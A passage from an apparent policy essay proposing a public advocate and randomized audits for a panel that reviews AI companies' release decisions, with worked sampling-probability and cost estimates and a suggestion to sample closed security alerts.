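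The advocate would also have to decide which part of the public to represent. Patients may want the hospital group's model back while the people who drink the utility's water want it kept offline. Chayes described a similar split in Norwalk, Connecticut, where black and Puerto Rican parents disagreed about whether to continue an integration plan that bused only minority pupils. The advocate in an AI dispute could appoint separate lawyers for such groups, or at least tell the panel that they disagree.

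The office shouldn't replace private applicants. Chayes mentions a lawsuit that led to the restructuring of Alabama's mental hospitals. It began with employees unhappy about cuts to the mental health budget. People with selfish motives sometimes bring important cases that an official advocate, worried about its own budget, might avoid.

### Checking decisions at random

The panel could also check a random sample of decisions that nobody challenged or that it had refused to hear. Companies would not know which decisions it would pick, and the panel would learn how often its filter misses a mistake.

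The earlier example had 60 decisions a year. Six were wrong, and three of those never got a hearing. Suppose the panel heard 15 cases, leaving 45 decisions that nobody had reviewed, including the three wrong ones. It picks 9 of the 45 at random, and an engineer and a lawyer spend two weeks on each. The chance that it misses all three mistakes is:

**36/45 × 35/44 × 34/43 ≈ 0.50**

The panel therefore has about an even chance each year of picking at least one wrong decision, and on average it will pick 0.6 a year. If each check costs $200,000, the total is $1.8 million a year, slightly less than the cost of one full hearing. That is about $3 million for each mistake found, assuming the engineer and the lawyer always recognise a mistake when they see one.

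Over five years the panel would check 45 of 225 decisions. If it found three mistakes, the best estimate would be 15 among all 225, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 4 to 38. The filter would be working fairly well if the true number were 4, but if it were 38, about one in six of the decisions it screened out would be wrong, and the panel would have good reason to loosen it. Five years is a long time in this field, and the panel would still not know whether the filter needed loosening.

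The panel could find more of the serious mistakes by checking every decision to publish weights and a smaller share of other decisions. To estimate the total number of mistakes, it would then have to adjust for some decisions being more likely to be checked than others. Most checks would still come after the release, so they would do more to improve later decisions than to prevent harm from the one being checked.

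A sample from a company's list of decisions also can't include anything the company didn't consider a decision. When OpenAI's engineers saw unauthorised traffic in May 2026 and didn't understand it, they would have had no reason to put it on such a list. The panel should therefore also randomly sample the security alerts that companies closed without acting.
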